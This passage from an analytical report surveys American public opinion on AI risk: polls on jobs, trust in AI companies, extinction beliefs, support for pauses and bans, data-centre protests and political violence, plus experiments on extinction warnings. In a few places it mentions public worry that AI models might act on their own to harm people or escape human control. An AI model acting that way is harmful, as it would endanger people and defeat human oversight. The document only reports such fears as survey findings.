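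Question wording can reverse the usual gap, in which more people worry about AI's effect on society than on themselves. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Pew's August 2024 survey, 43% of the public thought AI would harm them and 24% thought it would benefit them. According to KIRO 7, a Seattle television station, 17% expected a positive impact on the country and about twice as many expected a negative one. More people therefore expected harm to themselves than to the country, but Pew had asked about "harm" and "benefit" to the person and about a positive or negative "impact" on the country. In 2026 Pew used matching wording and answer options for both questions, and the usual gap appeared. The 2026 figures are therefore a better guide, and the fall from 43% to 31% in the share expecting personal harm is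 not evidence that Americans had come to feel safer.

Questions worded differently get more positive answers. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that 45% agreed that using AI in science and technology would make life better for "the average person", while 35% agreed that it would make life worse. The mention of science may have made respondents think of medical research. In Verasight's *AI leaves more Americans anxious than excited* (2026), 61% agreed that they felt anxious about the rise of AI, and 48% that they were excited about what it could bring to their lives. The two figures add up to 109%, so at least 9% agreed with both.

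*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent surveys and finds more negative than positive views in every one. Many people choose a middle answer when they can, as 37% did when Pew asked in June 2026 whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI. Pollsters can therefore be fairly confident that more Americans dislike AI than like it, but much less confident about what percentage feel threatened by it.

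A respondent can also expect a particular harm without calling AI bad for them overall. In Pew's February survey, 71% thought AI would make their personal information less secure, more than twice the share who expected a negative personal impact. Some presumably thought the benefits would make up for it, and others may have thought losing a little more privacy would hardly matter.

Expectations of personal harm from AI seem to vary more by income than by party. In the March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 60% of people in households earning less than $50,000 a year expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 41% in households earning more than $200,000. The figures were 59% for Democrats and 52% for Republicans. The parties differed more on the risks of AI in general. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported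 that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called those risks very serious in a September Economist/YouGov poll.

### Fewer jobs, but not mine

The gap between personal and societal worry is widest for work. In March 2026, 70% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would probably reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% in April 2025. But only 30% of those with a job were concerned that AI might make their own obsolete, up from 21%.

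Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 29% of adults were worried in February and March about losing their job or having their hours cut because of AI. Because 30% of those adults weren't working, the figure to compare with Quinnipiac's 30% is the share of workers who were worried, about 41%. Annenberg's question also covered shorter hours, which are less serious than losing a job, and this probably explains much of the difference. When Annenberg surveyed people again in the summer, 58% expected AI to have a negative effect on employment generally.

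Workers can consistently believe that AI will reduce the number of jobs and that they will keep their own. If AI eliminates one job in ten over the next decade, everyone who predicted fewer jobs will have been right, and so will the nine in ten workers who expected to keep theirs. Employers can also cut jobs by not replacing people who leave, so a 50-year-old accountant might be quite safe while her daughter can't find a first job.

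Workers as a group would be too optimistic if, for example, they estimated their own risk at 4% on average when the true figure was 10%. Neil Weinstein and other psychologists have found this kind of error for many other risks. Pollsters would have to ask workers for probabilities to detect it, but Quinnipiac and Annenberg asked how concerned or worried they were.

### Why extinction is different

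Consider a 30-year-old woman who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone by 2050. If she would otherwise have a 95% chance of living until then, she should put her own chance of being killed by AI at 9.5% or more:

0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095

She can't conclude, as the accountant can, that the harm will probably fall on someone else. Her 90-year-old grandfather could reasonably give a much lower figure for himself, because he will probably die of something else first. People who use "extinction" to include the death of *nearly* everyone could hope to survive, but few would have good reason to expect it.

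This argument applies to risk estimates, not to worry. The woman may care more about her children, or about humanity having no future, than about her own death. If so, she can consistently worry more for humanity than for herself while giving almost the same probability to human extinction and to her own death in it. But she would be mistaken to give humanity a 10% chance of dying out by 2050 and herself a 1% chance of dying with it.

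The surveys don't show how many people think AI could wipe out humanity but overlook that this would include them. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reported that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat from AI to human survival, although they were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. Someone can be concerned about a 1% chance of extinction, so we can't assume that all of the 73% expect to die. The 43% in the Clearer Thinking study didn't necessarily overlook their own risk either. Their answers were about AI's effects in general, and the concerns that participants rated highest, such as misinformation and scams, harm only some people. A proper test would ask the same people how likely AI is to kill everyone and how likely it is to kill them, over the same period.

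### What people think the companies want

People who expect AI to harm them may not have a company in mind. In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked people what type of AI first came to mind (*American Trends Panel Wave 187*, 2026). Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, followed by robots and science fiction at 8%. Only 1% named technology companies. The question prompted people to name a kind of product, so this understates how often they think about the companies, but the result is still a reason not to read "AI will harm me" as "OpenAI will harm me".

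When pollsters do ask about the companies, most people see selfish motives as well as good ones. In May 2026 CBS News (2026) and YouGov asked 2,064 adults whether AI companies and developers were trying to encourage AI's use for each of four purposes:

- to replace human workers (78% said yes)
- to give themselves more power (78%)
- to make scientific and medical advances (71%)
- to make tasks easier for people (68%)

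Since 78% said yes to power and 71% to scientific advances, at least 49% must have said yes to both. Most Democrats (83%) and Republicans (75%) believed that the companies want power.

Replacing workers is the motive on this list that comes closest to a personal threat. An illustrator who thinks the companies want to replace her can blame them if she loses commissions. But CBS didn't ask whether people think the companies would risk lives to gain power, which is different from wanting it.

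In Pew's February survey, 59% of respondents had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in August 2024. Even more, 67%, had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI, up from 62%. Quinnipiac asked whether the people and organisations leading AI development represented respondents' interests. The share saying no rose from 37% in April 2025 to 47% in March 2026, while 5% said yes in both years. Most of the rest said they didn't know enough to judge. Among people who felt they knew a great deal about AI, 64% said no.

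Some polls measure trust in businesses generally, not just in AI developers. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reported that 27% of respondents trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30% to 20%. These businesses include banks that screen loan applications with AI and supermarkets that use it to order milk, so the poll is weak evidence about trust in Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

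An older survey comes closer to Reichstadter's accusation. In 2023 the Sentience Institute, a research group, found that only 23% of American adults trusted AI companies to put safety over profits, according to *Public opinion on AI safety*. But people can distrust a company without fearing it. Many airline passengers would doubt that their airline puts safety over profits, yet they board anyway because they believe that regulators and the fear of a crash keep it careful.

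### Rising anger

Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reported that the share of American adults who describe themselves as angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Half said they were worried. The researchers surveyed 5,154 people online in the latest round and weighted the answers to match the population, but they didn't draw the sample at random, so the percentages are less certain than the large sample might suggest.

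Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) found a similar rise among Americans aged 14 to 29, with 31% agreeing that AI made them angry, up from 22% a year earlier. The share who felt excited fell from 36% to 22%, while the share who felt anxious held steady at about 42%. If fear were simply growing, we would expect anxiety to have risen too.

Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner argue that anger usually comes with blaming someone. If they are right, more young people may now blame someone. But Gallup asked them to complete the sentence "Artificial intelligence makes me…", so their answers don't show whom they blame. It could be Sam Altman, an employer who has stopped hiring, or a classmate who gets better marks by cheating.

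Gallup researcher Zach Hrynowski suggested in Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026) that worsening prospects for entry-level workers might be driving Gen Z's anger. This is plausible. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 81% of Gen Z adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, more than in any older generation. But only 26% of employed Gen Z adults were concerned about losing their own job to AI, no higher than among older workers. If Hrynowski is right, much of the anger may come from people still looking for work, whom Quinnipiac didn't ask about their own prospects.

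Anger was most common among young people who never used AI. Of these, 59% were angry and 60% anxious, compared with 18% and 28% of daily users. Anger and anxiety seem to go together, as they did in Lu and colleagues' study. Using AI may reduce both, or people who hate it may refuse to use it. Daily users were about as angry as the year before, so most of the increase in anger must have come from people who used AI less often.

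### The question that pollsters have left out

To measure the feeling directly, a pollster would have to ask something like "Do you think that any AI company is putting you or your family in danger?" and then which company and what danger. None of the surveys above did this. In November 2026, YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) asked about the heads of major AI companies, but someone might distrust them over money or politics without feeling endangered.

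Combining answers to existing survey questions doesn't show how many people feel personally endangered by AI companies. In Pew's February survey, 31% expected AI to affect them negatively and 59% had little or no confidence in AI companies. From those totals alone, the share who gave both answers could be anywhere from zero to 31%. Pew could work out the overlap from its data, but a person who gave both answers might still blame someone else for the harm, such as a boss or a foreign government.

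Questions about AI's likely impact can also miss people who feel endangered. Someone who agrees with Dario Amodei that AI has a 75% chance of going very well and a 25% chance of going very badly could reasonably tell Pew that she expects a positive impact on her life, and Pew would count her as an optimist. She might also be furious that a company is taking a one-in-four chance with her life.

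## Whether people who see a threat want political action, bans or violence

In the early summer of 2026, about one American voter in four thought AI was likely to wipe out humanity, but hardly any of them counted it among their main political concerns. Most Americans tell pollsters that they want slower development and stricter rules, but saying so takes no effort. They have acted most readily against data centres, where the harm is local and a town council can often stop it. Published estimates of support for political violence range from a few per cent to more than a third, mostly because researchers ask about it in different ways.

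### Expecting extinction and voting on something else

*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters that The Argument, an American magazine, conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% listed AI as one of their top two issues. Of all the voters polled, 25% said extinction was likely but did not list AI among their top two issues.

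By subtraction, around 7% of voters who expected extinction made AI a priority (about 2% of all voters), compared with around 5% of everyone else (about 4% of all voters). The published figures are too heavily rounded to show whether the two groups differ. Even allowing for rounding, roughly nine in ten of the voters who expected extinction put two other issues first.

"Don't care" is a harsh description of these people. A voter who is behind on the rent and whose mother needs an operation might rank AI third and still care about it a great deal. But most people who sincerely expected everyone they knew to die soon would surely rank that above petrol prices.

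Jain's explanation is that the danger "stays theoretical" while voters see no effect on their own lives. He compares it to abortion, where polls taken before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022 didn't show how badly the ruling would hurt Republicans. In The Argument's poll, voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, which Jain describes as the two already most exposed to AI. This fits his explanation in the case of jobs, because they disappear a few at a time and the early losses warn other workers, but extinction might come without such a warning.

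Voters may also think of extinction as distant. Expecting it in 2150, rather than by 2035, would give them good reason to vote on more immediate concerns such as rent. A pollster could test this by asking people when they expect extinction and checking whether those who give an early date are more likely to make AI a priority.

A lack of efficacy could have the same effect, because a voter who cares about AI needs a candidate to vote for. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 American adults in late September 2026. In that survey, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. These figures cover all adults, so they don't show whether people who expect extinction are unusually pessimistic about politicians.

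These explanations all assume that the 27% meant what they said. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller argued that many people have no settled view on most issues and build an answer from whatever comes to mind when a pollster asks. In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans which of several dangers was most likely to cause human extinction. About 4% chose AI and about 42% chose nuclear war. Opinion has moved since then, and a person can think both are likely, but the result suggests that an answer about AI alone may be a loose way of saying that AI is dangerous. Shallow answers are probably the largest part of the explanation, because the other accounts don't easily explain why so few of the 27% made AI a priority.

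The poll also predates September 2026, when Jacob Coxon's resignation and the debate that followed made extinction front-page news, so more voters may now put AI in their top two. The AP-NORC survey doesn't show whether they do, because people rated each goal separately and didn't have to choose between them. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but about as many said the same of protecting workers, and most said it of the economy and the environment.

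### Fear for a job and fear for a trade

Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own. He pictured self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). He fears for himself and for truck drivers in general, and a large international survey suggests that these two fears have different political effects.

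*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) analyses a survey of 8,234 working-age adults, just over 2,000 each in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. The polling organisation More in Common conducted the survey in June and July 2026. Jacobs is affiliated with Oxford University and Google DeepMind, which supported the survey.

Jacobs built separate indices of personal and societal threat. The personal index combines four answers: how likely AI is to replace the respondent's job within ten years, how likely it is to change that job significantly, and how it will affect the quality and number of jobs in the respondent's industry. The societal index covers the quality and number of jobs nationally, the economy, national politics and the country in general. Workers in Britain and America thought AI was worse for society than for themselves, which matches the American polls. Workers in Denmark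 and especially India thought it was worse for themselves, although the Indian respondents were surveyed online and 77% had a degree.

For his political analysis, Jacobs set these indices aside and first used only the question about losing one's own job. Workers who thought AI was more likely to replace them were *less* pessimistic about its effect on their country's politics. For each standard deviation increase in expected replacement, pessimism was 0.08 to 0.30 standard deviations lower, depending on what people valued most about work. Surprisingly, these workers were no more or less likely to intend to vote for a right-wing or populist party, although earlier research had linked automation to votes for such parties.

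Many people who expect AI to take over their job don't see this as a threat. A designer, for example, might expect AI to do everything she does now and expect to run a bigger studio as a result. Among people who expected replacement, about half of those who valued work mainly for its purpose, its company or its status thought AI would improve the availability of work in their industry, compared with 23% of those who worked mainly for pay and benefits.

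Jacobs therefore also measured whether people expected AI to harm jobs in their industry. Those who did were much more pessimistic about AI's political effects, by 0.41 to 0.54 standard deviations. In Britain, where he had asked extra questions, they also believed more strongly that the political and economic system is rigged for the rich and powerful. They were still no more likely to plan a populist vote, and in two of the four groups they were less likely.

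The British respondents also said whether they agreed with "burning down" or dismantling broken political institutions. Among people who worked for pay or for purpose, those who expected AI to harm their industry agreed slightly more (by 0.10 and 0.14 standard deviations, respectively). Among people who worked for status, those who expected harm agreed no more than the rest. "Burning down" is presumably a figure of speech here, so the answers reflect impatience with institutions and are very weak evidence about support for violence.

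The largest of these associations is probably inflated. People rated AI's effects on their industry and on politics on the same scale, from very positive to very negative, so anyone who dislikes AI in general would have rated both negatively. The rigged-system question is better evidence because it was not about AI. But people who already think the system is rigged may expect AI to harm their industry, and Jacobs stresses that his data cannot show which belief came first.

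The contrast between the two measures fits research on protest by Martijn van Zomeren and his colleagues, who found that people act when they think someone is wronging their *group*. A truck driver who expects to lose his job has a political grievance, rather than just a personal problem, if he thinks every truck driver will lose out while somebody else gets rich.

### When fear of AI goes with support for more of it

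In January 2026 the polling company Ipsos examined whether people who think AI is dangerous oppose its military use. It surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany, Taiwan and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. They also rated AI's benefits and four risks: unemployment, loss of control over people's lives, the manipulation of voters and threats to humanity's existence.

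Before their survey for *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) predicted that people who saw more risk would be less supportive of the AI uses it covered, but these people were slightly more supportive. With other views held constant, each extra point of perceived risk on a seven-point scale was associated with 0.10 points more support, compared with 0.45 for each point of perceived benefit. The association with risk remained for the fully autonomous weapon, the least popular use in every country.

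Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some respondents think AI is powerful and expect hostile countries to build it anyway, so they want their own side to have it too. Another possible explanation is that people who rate the risks highly simply regard AI as important, for good and ill. Some people also tend to give high ratings to whatever a pollster asks about. This tendency might explain the survey's second surprising result, that people with more confidence in international rules were more supportive of military AI.

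The survey measured societal concern, not perceived personal threat, and an effect of 0.10 is small. But if the first explanation were right, it would matter a lot for the politics of AI, because voters who accept that reasoning could be very afraid of AI and still want OpenAI to develop it faster. Frontier AI companies give the same reasoning for continuing their work.

### Slowing down, pausing and banning

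In polls by news organisations and universities, which have no obvious stake in the answer, most Americans favour slower AI development and more regulation. In the AP-NORC survey, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say it was too fast (76% and 54%). In March, 74% told Quinnipiac University (2026) that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% in April 2025.

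CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI's development but not to stop it, even though most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Many people must therefore have this worry and still want companies to keep building AI, but more slowly.

Campaign groups have also commissioned polls, often about more drastic measures. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, paid for *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults by the firm Bryson Gillette. The institute announced that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable.

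That 64% combines two positions, roughly those of Pause AI and Stop AI, that activists consider different. "Not until it is proven safe" is easy to agree with, because few people would tell a stranger that a company should build something superhuman before knowing it was safe. Someone who chose it might accept a government testing scheme or insist on a mathematical proof that never comes.

The Sentience Institute asked about a ban more directly in 2023, and about 63% of Americans supported banning the development of AI that is smarter than humans. CBS found little support for stopping AI three years later, probably because people were answering a different question rather than because support had collapsed. Someone can want to ban smarter-than-human AI and still want to keep the chatbot they use.

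Support also depends on the background that pollsters give. In April 2023 YouGov told Americans that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter calling for a pause, and about 60% supported one. Rethink Priorities asked a similar question in the same period but mentioned that other experts disagreed, and estimated 51% support and 25% opposition. The two polls also used different samples and methods, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

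| Survey | What people were choosing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labow, September 2026 | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at the right pace? | 64% too fast |
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | Is the government doing enough to regulate AI? | 74% no |
| Rutgers University, August 2026 | Strict regulation because of the risks, or minimal regulation to promote innovation? | 59% strict, 25% minimal |
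| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | Support or oppose a pause, with both sides mentioned? | 51% support, 25% oppose |

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a group that campaigns for safeguards on advanced AI, gives people even more background. In a June 2026 question, AIPI (2026) told voters that government experts would test advanced models before release to see whether they could help with cyberattacks, bioweapons or nuclear attacks. It then gave the supporters' case. A voter who had never heard of such tests would have learned about three kinds of catastrophe before giving an opinion. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) also sets out the opposing case, including the argument that premature rules would give China a strategic advantage.

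Questions of this kind are reasonable for predicting how people would react to a debate in which both sides get a fair hearing, but they are a poor guide to what people already think. On at least one point, though, surveys with different sponsors gave similar results, with very few Americans wanting the companies to speed up. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 5% favoured fast development without regulation, and in AP-NORC's, 8% said AI was developing too slowly.

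None of these totals show that feeling threatened makes people want restrictions. The best evidence on that comes from a 2025 paper by Justin Bullock and four colleagues, which analysed the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey. People who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support both slowing it down and banning advanced systems. So were people who trusted the government more, while those who trusted AI companies more were less likely to. The finding about the government suggests that efficacy matters even for opinions, and that a ban appeals more to people who believe officials could enforce it.

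Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, seems to blame President Trump without trusting the Democrats on AI. Ortutay and Sanders report that she told the Associated Press Trump's approach was to "allow these companies to do whatever they want". In the same poll, 67% of Americans disapproved of his handling of AI. If Democrats offer a clear alternative, voters like Stewart will be able to act on their opinions in a way that most could not in 2026.

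### Data centres, where people do act

Some Americans who would not join a protest against superintelligence have spent months going to evening planning meetings about data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI. A 2025 report by Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, counted 142 activist groups in 24 states. It estimated that local opposition had blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. For the following three months alone, it estimated that $98 billion of projects were blocked or delayed. According to Ortutay and Sanders, data centres were a prominent issue in major midterm races by October 2026.

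In Tucson, Arizona, residents packed public meetings in the summer of 2025 to oppose Project Blue, a huge data centre complex that would have used a lot of water and electricity in a desert city. The city council voted unanimously against it in August. This did not stop the project, which the developer then pursued outside the city with a design that used less water.

Project Blue's opponents were in a much better position to protest than people worried about extinction. They knew where the harm would fall, roughly when, and who the developer was. Seven elected officials who lived nearby were about to vote on the project. The opponents already belonged to the threatened group, the people of Tucson, and could see their neighbours turning up. Van Zomeren's work on protest would predict that people act under these conditions, which resemble those of the 1969 draft lottery.

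Local opposition to data centres is weaker evidence about fear of AI. Opponents mostly complain about electricity bills, water, noise and the loss of farmland, and many would oppose a cement works just as strongly. The dollar figures for delayed projects are also uncertain, because developers often delay projects for several reasons at once, such as waiting for a grid connection. Still, activists who fear superintelligence can join these campaigns and seek the same council vote as residents who object to the noise, because nobody can train a frontier model without a data centre.

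Opposition to data centres also doesn't show whether nearness or efficacy matters more, because opponents in Tucson lived nearby and could influence the decision. Researchers could compare towns where the council has the final say with towns where the state can overrule it. If efficacy matters more, people in the second group should protest less, even with the same noise and bills.

### Why polls disagree about violence

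A question about violence against AI companies would be hard to ask well, as polls about other targets show. In April 2025 the Network Contagion Research Institute, which studies online extremism, reported that 38% of Americans thought murdering Donald Trump would be at least somewhat justified, and 31% thought the same about Elon Musk. Musk controls a frontier AI company, but he was also cutting federal agencies on Trump's behalf at the time, and people's hatred of him that spring was mostly not about AI.

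Other polls produced much lower figures. In September 2025, around the time of the murder of conservative activist Charlie Kirk, YouGov asked whether it was ever justified for citizens to resort to violence to achieve political goals, and 11% said yes while 72% said no. In December 2024, Emerson College asked voters about the killing of Brian Thompson, the head of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare, and 17% called the killer's actions acceptable while 68% called them unacceptable. Among voters under 30, 41% called them acceptable, although the sample of 1,000 included too few young people for a precise figure.

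The Thompson case is probably the closest parallel to an attack on the head of an AI company. Many Americans believe that health insurers knowingly let people die for profit, and Guido Reichstadter accused Anthropic of much the same thing. But far more Americans have fought an insurer over a bill or a refused treatment than have been harmed in a way they could blame on Dario Amodei, so 17% might be too high an estimate for AI.

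Much of the gap between 38% and 11% comes from how the researchers counted. YouGov counted only respondents who said yes, while the institute used a scale starting at "not at all justified" and counted every answer above that as some degree of justification. The 38% would therefore include someone who would never condone a murder but chose the second-lowest point to show that they loathed Trump.

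Careless answers make this worse. Suppose that 10% of people click at random on a seven-point scale on which only the lowest answer counts as rejecting violence, and that 3% of the attentive people really do support it. The random clickers will land on one of the six supportive answers six times out of seven, so the pollster will report:

0.10 × 6/7 + 0.90 × 0.03 ≈ 0.11

The result is 11%, nearly four times the true level among attentive respondents. With a yes-or-no question, the same people would produce about 8%. Careless answers can't explain a figure as high as 38%, but they can easily outnumber sincere ones when the true figure is 2% or 3%.

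Sean Westwood and three colleagues tested both problems in *Current research overstates American support for political violence* (2022). They gave people short reports of specific crimes, such as a driver hitting political opponents with a car, and checked whether they remembered basic details. Those who failed the check were much more likely to endorse the violence. The team also asked whether the attacker should face criminal charges, and nearly everyone said yes, including many who had called the attack justified. The researchers' median estimate of support for political violence was 2.9%, compared with 18.5% in earlier studies.

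A vague question also lets people choose their own example. People who are asked whether violence is "ever" justified may think of the American Revolution. If the question is about "violence against AI companies", one person might imagine a brick thrown through an office window at night and another a bomb in a crowded lobby. A useful poll would describe a single act, check that people had read the description and ask what should happen to the person who did it.

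A survey of support for violence would need to ask whether respondents felt endangered, because the overall level of support cannot show whether fear is the reason for it. Miles Armaly and Adam Enders studied which Americans endorse political violence in general. The strongest predictors included a sense of being a victim, authoritarian attitudes and populism. Anxiety and a feeling of powerlessness were weaker predictors. This fits the idea that people who feel both threatened and helpless are more sympathetic to violence, but it suggests that feeling wronged matters more than feeling afraid. Helplessness alone also cannot explain attacks like the one on Sam Altman's home, because far more people feel helpless than commit such attacks.

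## Experiments on how warnings about AI change belief and willingness to act

Warnings of catastrophe make people think AI is somewhat more dangerous. They have had less effect on the policies people want, and few researchers have checked whether warnings lead anyone to act. Polls can't establish these effects, but experiments can help because researchers choose at random who reads a warning. A clear difference afterwards between readers and non-readers is then probably due to the warning.

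### Headlines about catastrophe

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest test of extinction warnings. The two University of Zurich political scientists ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third another 4,800 Americans. In each experiment, one group read five headlines with short opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity, a second read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in content but not in tone.

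Headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving up one point and the rest not changing their rating. On a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31, which was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran.

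The University of Zurich wrote in its press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that the texts had "amplified fears", but participants had estimated risks, not reported how afraid they were. The capability question was also ambiguous, since participants rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each harm. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the problem and later added separate questions about how likely each harm was within ten years and how much it would matter.

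They mainly wanted to test a common criticism, that extinction warnings distract people from the harm AI is already doing and so suit the companies. They found no consistent sign of this. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after the adjustment. In the third, they rated it 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance. People in the third experiment also thought present harms much more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

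This is good evidence that an individual can worry about both extinction and present harms from AI. It is weaker evidence about newspapers and parliaments, where time spent on extinction can't be spent on problems such as biased hiring software. Hoes referred to "sci-fi doom" when announcing the results, which may suggest a bias against worries about extinction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* criticises the phrase but points out that any such bias would have pushed Hoes towards finding that these worries distract people from present harms.

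Longer reading can have clearer effects. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about severe dangers from AI, including one that compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, they took a more negative view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence that testing could make AI safe. By the researchers' calculation, the answers about society were about 147,000 times more probable if people's views had changed than if they hadn't, and the answers about safety testing were 37 times more probable. It was unclear whether readers had become more likely to think that humans would lose control of AI.

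The other 718 participants read neutral articles, because the study mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms affects opinion. It had almost no effect. Hou and colleagues, publicly funded academics with no obvious stake in the result, included the frightening articles to check that a single reading session could change views at all. They measured the change within the group that read those articles instead of comparing it with the people who read neutral ones, so some of the change may come from answering the questions twice, although that is unlikely to explain such a strong result.

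In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), a short prompt about AI's long-term effects made no significant difference to whether officials expected AI to be good or bad for the country between then and 2100.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public event at Harvard with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares argued for 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions.

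*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares 89 attendees' survey answers from before and after the event. The survey asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%.

The 20-point rise in the median makes the change look bigger than it was. Attendees chose one of seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its range, so the median rose 20 points by moving up one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The mean rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of attendees gave the same answer both times.

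People who had known little about the subject changed their minds most:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The simplest explanation is that people who knew the arguments beforehand had already taken them into account. But the survey asked about familiarity only after the event, and someone whose estimate had just jumped might decide in hindsight that they had known very little. The fall among experts comes from just two people.

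The audience was also far from typical. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. This could bias the result in either direction. People who choose to attend a talk with that title may be unusually open to its argument, but many of them already had high estimates and so could not raise them as much.

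Without a control group, we can't tell how much of the six-point change came from the arguments. Some people may have thought harder about the question the second time, or felt they ought to give a higher answer after listening to Soares. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, the share who raised their estimate would fall from 33% to 22%. The organisers could have avoided most of these problems by holding a lottery for seats and also surveying the losers. Both authors were also on stage, and Soares had a book to promote.

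### Which warnings people say would move them

Some campaigners who worry about extinction have concluded that they should talk about other issues. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three were about jobs, three were about children, and the rest were about mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them do something like sign a petition or contact a representative.

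Messages about jobs ranked first, those about children second and those about existential risk last. The existential risk messages ranked last or second-last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds.

This ranking shows which messages people said would motivate them most, but not whether any message works. A message could rank last and still be persuasive. The ranking could also look the same whether the best message would lead 3% of people to sign a petition and the worst 2.9%, or the best 30% and the worst none. The test had no comparison group that saw no message, and nobody had to sign anything.

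Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the result partly to the *self-reference effect*, the tendency to remember information better when it relates to oneself. Most people can picture losing a job or having a child in trouble, but nobody has lived through anything like an AI takeover. The researchers consider a possible counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which changed American opinion about nuclear weapons, but reply that its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War.

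Trippenbach and colleagues are probably right that extinction is hard to imagine, but a message about it could easily be personal. "AI could kill your daughter" refers to someone's own life at least as directly as a message about employment. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of the effect for AI. A simple test would be to give people two versions of the same warning, one about humanity and one about themselves and their families.

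Their other main explanation, that people avoid reminders of death, fits the results less well. Messages about children did well, and focus group participants repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers whose families blamed chatbots for their suicides. These cases are also reminders of death, yet they seem to have drawn people in.

Staff of the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations wrote the paper. They want to mobilise the public and write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had some reason to hope that extinction messages would do well. On the other hand, the test confirmed the advice that the Seismic Foundation had already drawn from its own polling.

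Extinction arguments may work better with politicians in meetings, who can ask questions, than with people choosing between four one-line messages. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post that largely accepts this advice, mentions that a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI used such arguments to win over more than a hundred British parliamentarians.

### From worry to policies and petitions

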